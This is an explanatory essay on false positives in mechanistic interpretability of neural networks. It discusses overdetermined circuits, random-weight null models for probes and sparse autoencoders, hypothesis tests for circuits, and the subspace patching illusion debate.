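*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same evidence. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them. For instance, many probes may fit the same activations equally well. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour.

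The paper's example of overdetermination is a network in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input $X$. The output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a circuit, we set every part outside it to zero.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, A set to 1 | $X=0$, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
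| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Only the last two columns, where we interfere with one part at a time, show that the correct circuit contains both parts.

The usual remedy for underspecification is to restrict the explanations under consideration, for example by allowing only simple probes or preferring the smallest circuit. This would backfire in the example, because it would eliminate the correct circuit and leave a tie between the two wrong ones. Resolving overdetermination requires new interventions for which the candidate explanations predict different results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions those are. Even where restricting the candidates is the right remedy, it will make the researcher more confident in a false explanation if the true one isn't among those allowed.

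Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives of this kind in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. The model then usually ranked the first step's answer ("Simba") above the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

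A researcher who found one of these subsets could easily have reported it as the group responsible. But it looks as though many neurons each push the answer slightly, and any large enough group of them can change the answer when the decision is close, so this probably isn't a case of two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and alternative subsets were much more common when the model's confidence was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this difference is tentative.

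### Can all the explanations be true?

Perhaps it doesn't matter that several explanations fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. Nobody thinks that one of them must be a false positive. If explanations of a network are equivalent in this way, we should count them as one explanation, with the prior odds of the whole group.

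There is good evidence that this sometimes happens. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees, for example, A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They ran an automated search on five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training text, and found 75 circuits. Circuits for common and rare tokens had noticeably different edges. However, the edges specific to one token group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers successfully tried them on small models trained to use different parts for two different rules. They didn't examine differences between token positions or between features inside a component,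 so the circuits could still differ at that level.

The reply works for these circuits because researchers can swap them without changing the computation in any way the tests could detect. But *Explanation Multiplicity* measured what its circuits do and found that those giving conflicting accounts of early and late layers were not interchangeable. Those explanations can't all be true of the same computation, even if each scores well.

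The analogy with physics also fails for circuits A and B. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations predict the same result for every experiment, but the explanations based on A and B make the same predictions only until someone interferes with one of the parts. Someone who believed the A-only explanation and removed A to stop the behaviour would find that nothing changed.

A single neuron can be read as NAND or NOR depending on the cutoff, which implies that its activation is highest when no inputs are on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are. Both labels correctly describe part of what the neuron does, but a better description would be that it counts inputs. The labels conflict only if they are meant to say which distinction the rest of the network uses. A researcher could test that by switching the neuron between its "none on" and "one on" values and seeing whether the output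 changes.

The reply is therefore a reason to make weaker claims. A circuit can be sufficient for a task even if many others are too, but calling it "the circuit for the task" implies that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues list several well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues', that use the stronger wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers one way to state the weaker claim precisely, by comparing simplified versions of circuits that leave out details of how each one works.

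### What makes an explanation more likely in advance

A mathematical argument can raise the prior odds by ruling out most of the alternatives. In the XOR example, logic alone reduced the possible algorithms to 56. But all 56 solve the task, so showing that one of them would work is not a reason to prefer it. To favor one of them, the argument has to show that networks of this kind are more likely to learn it than the others.

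Knowledge of the training data can give a reason to expect an explanation to be true before it is tested. Text often repeats names and phrases, so a model that can copy from earlier in a passage will predict it better, and it would be surprising if training produced no heads that copy. A network with random weights hasn't been trained, so the prior odds that it has learned to track the order of names are practically zero, even if an alignment map appears to show that it has. This kind of reasoning can also mislead. Earlier research had found that models behave differently on common and rare tokens, so it was reasonable to expect different mechanisms for them, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of different mechanisms.

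Researchers can also make a prediction before they look. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend stating what operation a component performs, then working out which later quantities should change when someone interferes with it and which should stay roughly the same. A successful prediction raises the posterior odds, which then serve as the prior odds for the next test. If an explanation starts with odds of 1/55 and passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 16, its odds rise to 0.29. A second such success would raise them to 4.7, a probability of 0.82.

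In the XOR network, though, all four formulas would have passed any number of further swaps, so testing a second prediction of the same kind would have left the probability of each at 0.25.

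## How often the methods find structure in networks that have learned nothing

Good prior odds help little if almost every claim passes the next test. We can measure a test's false-positive rate by running it where we know there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists did this by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

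A scan divides the brain into many small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tested each one separately. With 10,000 voxels and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 500 will look active by chance. The researchers deliberately left out the standard statistical corrections for this. The study showed that a common way of analysing scans produced false positives, but not that brain imaging fails when done properly or that any particular finding about living people was wrong.

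*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that lacks the relevant mechanism. Such a system is called a null model, and a neural network with random weights is an easy one to make. The false positives from a random network are often harder to remove than those in the original salmon study, because the network does respond differently to different texts, so collecting more data makes the result look firmer.

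### Saliency maps and control tasks

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights, all together or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, did not depend on the weights. Such maps can't reveal what the classifier has learned. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method's false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of data used to test it.

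A powerful probe can also memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by training probes on a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with about the same accuracy on the real task.

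A network's activations can help a probe predict random labels, because they identify the word and the probe can look up its label. Selectivity assumes they are no help. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although a comparison with random networks had suggested the opposite.

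A good control tests for the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes use a model's activations at one point in its written reasoning to predict whether patching them will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. It scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

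### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
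- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token) left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each input token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from texts that activated it. They then gave Llama texts with some tokens marked, and it predicted from the description alone whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The feature's score is the AUROC of these predictions.

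In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The 16 example features that Heap and colleagues print for each version give a rough idea of the numbers.

| Version | Average score | Features scoring 0.8 or more | Average entropy, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 10 of 16 | 0.52 |
| All weights random | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.07 |
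| Random except embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 11 of 16 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0 of 16 | 0.52 |

(Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. It is zero for a feature that responds to only one.)

The result doesn't hold for the smallest models, whose random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also note that in an earlier study of one-layer transformers, similar scores easily distinguished trained models from random ones.

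### Features of the text and features of the model

One reply is that the automated labelling explains much of this result. Most of the random networks' features respond to a single token, such as "vegetables" or the ampersand. These are the easiest features to describe, and a second model can check the description just by looking for the token. Simple features therefore score well, whether or not training produced them.

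Heap and colleagues measured entropy and found a difference between trained and random models that the scores had not shown. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in the trained models. Features with both high entropy and a high score were characteristic of the trained model. One of them, halfway through the network, responds to words about death and funerals and scored 0.87.

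A feature can also score highly with the wrong label. One feature of a fully random network scored 0.95 with the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", although all five examples printed with it contain the letters "cou", as in "couple".

A second reply is that SAEs may be finding structure in the text. Every occurrence of "vegetables" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers scramble this vector without erasing it, so an SAE can still detect it. The control supports this explanation, because scores fall to chance when a word no longer enters as the same vector each time, even though all the trained weights beyond the embeddings are kept.

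Heap and colleagues used toy data to test whether random layers only preserve the structure in their input or also add some. They generated data from 512 known features, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. SAEs needed far fewer active features to represent the original data than to represent unstructured noise. After the data and the noise had passed through the network, this gap was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to represent. Random networks can apparently both preserve structure and add it, but the experiments don't establish which matters more in a transformer.

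Despite both replies, a high score is still very weak evidence that a model learned to compute a feature. "This feature responds to the word 'vegetables'" can be true of a random network, but the claim that the network learned to compute that feature would be false.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting point, which still leaves a lot of room for learning. Its features scored 0.88 for how well their descriptions predicted their activity, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and the baseline did at least as well as the normal SAE in a test of editing facts. When they froze the weights that determine when each feature is active, only about 30% of the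 features scored above 0.7.

Their probing result is more like the original salmon study. They looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as the topic of a news article. In one comparison, the best feature was 70% accurate both in a normal SAE and in one with directions frozen completely at random. With 73,728 features to choose from, some were bound to match by luck.

### Testing a probe against a hundred random networks

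*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between the activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, but these are flukes that the usual corrections for multiple testing should remove. A probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance. This result is harder to correct for, because words like "awful" and "delightful" produce different activations even in a random network, and the probe can use those differences to classify the reviews.

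The proposed solution is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher chooses a score, such as probe accuracy, and runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, training a new probe for each. If $k$ of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

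*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing results, with 100 random copies each time. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The third result is that probes on a Pythia model can predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduces this to 38%, while the trained layers raise it slightly, so the trained model is clearly ahead by the last layers.

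A probe can get a lot of information about sentiment from the words alone, and the test measures only what training added to that. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have detected it.

Random weights are only one possible null, and different nulls answer different questions.

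| Null model | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Would an untrained network give the same result? |
| All layers random, embeddings trained | The learned word vectors | Is the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Are these particular neurons special, or would any axes do? |
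| Early checkpoint | The architecture and some of the training | Did the structure appear together with the ability? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | Could the probe have fitted any labels? |

A null is useful only if it could change the result. Rotating the activations barely affects a linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, but it severely tests the claim that a single neuron represents a concept. Early checkpoints were informative for the alignment maps that fitted algorithms to random Pythia models, because linear maps improved only as the model learned the task.

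How the weights are randomised also affects the results. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, redrawing the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave SAE results closer to the trained model's than using the original untrained weights did.

### Five tests for circuits

For circuits, the natural null model is often a random part of the same trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests and two lenient ones:

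1. **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
2. **Independence.** After someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. They measured the relationship, then shuffled the scores many times to see how strong it would look by chance.
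3. **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. To find out how much a useless connection appears to matter, they added a random path to the circuit and deleted one of its connections, at least 1,000 times per circuit. A real connection should have a larger effect than 90% of these.
4. **Sufficiency.** The circuit should be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits.
5. **Partial necessity.** Removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random one of the same size.

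The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known code, so the correct circuit was known. A third, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and a fourth, the docstring circuit, predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. The last two, both in GPT-2 small, are the Mary-and-John circuit and one that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

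| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Mary and John | Later year | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

(The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. For partial necessity, the table shows the comparison with random parts of the whole model. All four discovered circuits pass an easier comparison with parts outside the circuit.)

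The Mary-and-John circuit outperformed the full model on only 24% of prompts, and the other three discovered circuits did so on 10% or fewer. Removing about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, or half of those in the later-year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They are very unlikely to be arbitrary collections of parts, though they don't describe the computation exactly or completely.

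In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is perfect, and the circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. In a drug trial, by contrast, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and the researcher needs strong evidence to reject it. The usual 5% threshold in the strict tests therefore limits how often a perfect circuit fails, but not how often a bad one passes, which could happen because the researcher used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this second error for the equivalence and independence tests. The induction circuit's pass on independence is thus weaker evidence than it looks, especially as the dataset for that task had only 40 sequences.

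The two lenient tests give results in the expected direction, but partial necessity has a problem of its own. When Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit alone did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is correct.

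### From a null experiment to a false-positive rate

Suppose a researcher concludes that a model has learned a feature whenever the feature's description scores at least 0.8. Of the 48 features that Heap and colleagues print for the three kinds of random network, 37 would pass, so $\alpha$ is about 77%. With so few features, anything from 63% to 87% is plausible. Even if every genuine feature passed, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.3, so a passing score would raise the probability that a feature is genuine from 50% to 56%.

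We can also use $\alpha$ to set a limit on the PPV without knowing the prior odds. If a share $q$ of all the explanations tested on the trained network pass, the false ones among them can make up at most $\alpha$ of everything tested, so

$$\text{PPV} \geq 1 - \frac{\alpha}{q}$$

Ten of the 16 trained features pass, so $q$ is 63%. This is less than $\alpha$, so the formula can't rule out that every passing feature is of a kind that random networks also produce.

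Suppose the researcher also requires an entropy above 0.2, to exclude features that respond mostly to one token. Only one of the 48 random features passes both tests, compared with five of the 16 trained ones. With $\alpha$ at 2% and $q$ at 31%, the PPV would be at least 93%. This estimate is too high to trust, because it rests on six features and a cutoff chosen after seeing them. The stricter rule also rejects any genuine feature that responds to a single word. But the example shows that a null experiment that discredits one test can also help a researcher design a better one.

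Showing that $\alpha$ is very low takes many null runs. If none of $n$ independent null runs produces a false positive, we can be 95% confident only that $\alpha$ is below about $3/n$. Showing that $\alpha$ is below 0.9%, the level given earlier as necessary for a PPV of 0.9, would take about 330 runs with no false positives.

All of these calculations assume that false explanations of the trained network pass as often as explanations of the null model do. In reality there are several kinds of false explanation, and the overall rate is an average over them:

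$$\alpha = \sum_k w_k \alpha_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of false explanations that are of kind $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of that kind that pass. An experiment with one null model measures one $\alpha_k$. The overall rate at which false explanations pass is at least $w_k\alpha_k$, but it could be far higher. Suppose half of false explanations are of the kind found in random networks, and 2% of those pass, while 60% of the others do. The overall rate is then 31%, and the guarantee of 93% no longer holds.

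This matters most for circuits. GPT-2 small with random weights can't do the Mary-and-John task, so a test that requires a circuit to perform the task would have a false-positive rate of zero on random networks. The same test could still pass many wrong circuits in the trained model. Similarly, 85 different sub-networks of one small trained network all computed XOR perfectly.

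## When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An explanation of a trained network can pass a test for the wrong reason, even if an explanation of a random network would fail the same test. Researchers usually guard against this by intervening on the part of the network identified in the explanation, which catches cases where a probe can read information that the model never uses. However, some interventions create the effect they appear to reveal, and a search for the most effective intervention is likely to find them.

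### The subspace patching illusion

Activation patching usually replaces everything a component outputs. A concept may occupy only one direction in those numbers, so researchers also patch single directions. Suppose a component's activation is $a$ on the source prompt and $b$ on the prompt we want to change. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$b' = b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v$$

The new activation matches $a$ along $v$ and matches $b$ in every direction at right angles to $v$.

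Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change a model's behaviour through a route the model does not normally use. For example, suppose a layer holds just two numbers. The first is 1 when Mary comes before John in the sentence and −1 when John comes first, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but changing it would change the output, which for simplicity equals this number. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

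Now patch from a Mary-first sentence, $(1, 0)$, into a John-first sentence, $(-1, 0)$, along the direction halfway between the two, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations measure $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$b' = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1)$$

| What we patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
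| The disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant direction | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction halfway between | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch takes the difference between the sentences along the disconnected direction and adds half of it along the dormant one. The result seems to show where the model stores the order of the names, but this layer does not affect the output in normal use.

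Few researchers would pick the halfway direction by chance, but a popular method called distributed alignment search (DAS) can find it. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output, and here the halfway direction does that best.

### Indirect objects and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the Mary-and-John circuit. The S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, produce a signal that steers the attention of the Name Mover heads, in later layers, away from one of the two name positions. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output.

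The researchers used DAS to train one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. (A share above 100% means that the model came to favour the wrong name on average.)

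| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual stream direction passed the same checks.

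Makelov and colleagues also ran a null experiment. They gave an MLP random weights, trained a direction in its activations, and patched along that direction. They then added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the real MLP had. The effect therefore depends on where the MLP is and hardly at all on what it learned. They argue that most MLPs located between two communicating parts of a model will contain such a direction.

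The effect also appears when models recall facts. In the larger model GPT-2 XL, researchers tested 40 pairs of facts covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would make the model answer one fact's question with the other fact's answer, for example "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The patches often worked, but not after the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP also had a negligible effect.

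ROME replaces a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. In layers 20 to 35, the researchers could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the imitation achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Earlier work found that ROME succeeds even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and dormant routes would explain why. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a model stores a fact.

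### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these results as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use a tiny network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run where it is 5. Patching the third number makes the output 5, as expected, because that number carries the signal. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that if we remove the disconnected part of the third number's direction,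 the patched output is only 1.8. The obviously correct direction loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

This calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling it, as the original code does, restores the output to exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The illusory direction also passes, so the test cannot tell the two apart here. The network's single output reads only one direction, and both candidates reduce to that direction once we remove their disconnected parts. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels "correct" and "illusory" in this tiny network depend on the choice of axes, and that after a rotation the illusory direction plays the role of the correct one. They think the labels mean more in a real transformer, where a similar rotation would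 have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 small results differently. Wu and colleagues reproduced them, switching 4% of answers by intervening in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and regard the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the model's average logit difference starts at about 3.3, far higher than in that example, so removing 47% of it cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to about 6. Makelov and colleagues add that a circuit's computation is spread across several parts, so a part can matter without being able to switch the answer alone.

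Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing about factual recall. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than produce that one answer. They would require a direction to work on facts outside its training set.

The MLP may still contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and the patch may separate them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely. The experiment with random weights is the best reason to agree with them, since a random layer has not learned any signals. Both groups think that the order of the names is in the residual stream and that this MLP contributes little. Whether the MLP direction counts as a false positive depends on the threshold. It would pass a test that requires a 40% fall in the logit difference, but fail one that requires most answers to switch.

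### When part of a state does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of a patch with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it cannot exploit a direction that the search made up. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-number layer, patching the halfway direction changes the output by 1 and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −1, for a total of 0. Patching a part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only when patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

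They also worked out how large the excess can be. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction in which the state changes and the direction that the output reads. If these directions are the same for every prompt, then approximately

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The ratio is 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. For film reviews in a small Qwen model, a DAS direction in the last state before the output had 3.0 times the effect of the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of such effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The high scores therefore may not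 mean that DAS isolates concepts especially well.

Their results also weaken the original paper's advice to search in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions. DAS found effective directions even at places in the residual stream where copying the whole state had no significant effect. The effect of the successful direction in GPT-2 small may be somewhat inflated too, since it removed 141% of the logit difference, compared with 124% for the whole residual stream. However, if a layer does contain two signals that cancel, anyone relying on this comparison with the whole state will dismiss both.

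### Unnatural activations, backups and injected answers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind activation patching. The patch must not open a dormant route, the parts under study must account for all the routes, and the measure of success must reflect the property in question. The illusion violates the first assumption, but patching can also mislead when it opens no dormant route.

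An intervention may push activations outside their normal range and simply damage the model. Suppose a researcher deletes one SAE feature by passing the activation through the SAE without it. The SAE never rewrites an activation perfectly, so the model loses the feature and also everything that the SAE missed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a correction that keeps the SAE's error and changes only the feature:

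$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $D$ holds the features' directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the features' activities before and after the edit. Even this edit can produce an activation that would never occur naturally. Suggested checks include comparing it with other edits of the same size and using replacement values that occur on real text. The choice of replacement value can change which circuit a researcher finds.

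Backup components cause the opposite error by hiding a real effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They removed each layer's attention or MLP output in turn on 1,209 prompts and measured the direct and total effects on the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer contributes when everything else stays fixed. The total effect also includes the response of later layers.

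Removing a layer often did less damage than the layer's direct effect would predict. If later layers merely depended on it, the damage should usually have been at least that large. In one example, after the researchers removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally push the preferred answer down, did so less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

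Suppose a researcher counts a layer as important if removing it lowers the answer's logit by at least 1. If backups compensate for 70% of the loss, removing a layer that directly contributes 3 would lower the logit by only 0.9, and the layer would fail the test. Backups reduce the test's power to detect important parts. They also raise $\alpha$ for negative claims, such as "this layer plays no role in recalling facts".

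The third problem is that the injected content can satisfy the measure of success by itself. Wu and colleagues describe an algorithm that only returns the source prompt's answer. If we patch from "The Colosseum is in" and the model outputs "Rome", this algorithm fits perfectly, but the fit doesn't show how the model finds the answer, because we may have copied "Rome" after the model had already found it. Similarly, if we inject a direction for "rabbit" while a model is writing a poem and the next line ends in "rabbit", the direction may only have made that word more likely, without the model planning a rhyme.

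### What stricter tests rule out

**Resampling ablation** replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each replacement because results varied a lot between prompts. Resampling rules out the possibility that a component looks important only because the rest of the model malfunctions when that component outputs zero. But a component that carries only general context can still look important, because a random replacement changes the context as well. The head in Quirke's study of clock arithmetic may have been such a component.

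Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses an explanation to decide which replacements should not hurt the model's performance. Suppose we claim that the S-Inhibition heads signal only the position of the repeated name. We can then replace their output with what they produce on any other prompt where the repeated name has the same position, even if the names and places differ. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before even when we make all the permitted replacements at once. If the heads also carry the name itself, performance should fall.

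Causal scrubbing is good at rejecting explanations that leave out information the model uses, but it does not penalise unnecessary detail. For example, the claim that a head's output depends on every word of the prompt would pass, because the test could replace that output only with one from an identical prompt, which would change nothing.

**Interchange interventions**, the swaps that researchers use to test alignment maps, check whether a variable has the specific effect that an algorithm gives it. Carefully chosen prompts can rule out the possibility that a swap just inserts the second prompt's answer. Suppose the first prompt is about Mary and John and the second is about Ann and Tom. If we swap in only the order of the names from the second prompt, the model should change its answer from "Mary" to "John". The second prompt doesn't contain "John", so the model could not have copied that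 answer from it.

If the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance, about 740 are enough to estimate the success rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, according to a standard formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026). Asiaee also notes that the result depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Swapping each variable with 10% probability is a milder test than swapping each with 50% probability.

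Interchange interventions do not rule out the subspace illusion, because distributed alignment search (DAS) trains directions to pass this test. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports how far a trained subspace outperforms a random one and checks whether it transfers to related tasks. The random subspace is a weak control, because training can find an illusory direction that random choice would miss. Training a direction in a layer with random weights is a fairer control, because both directions are then trained.

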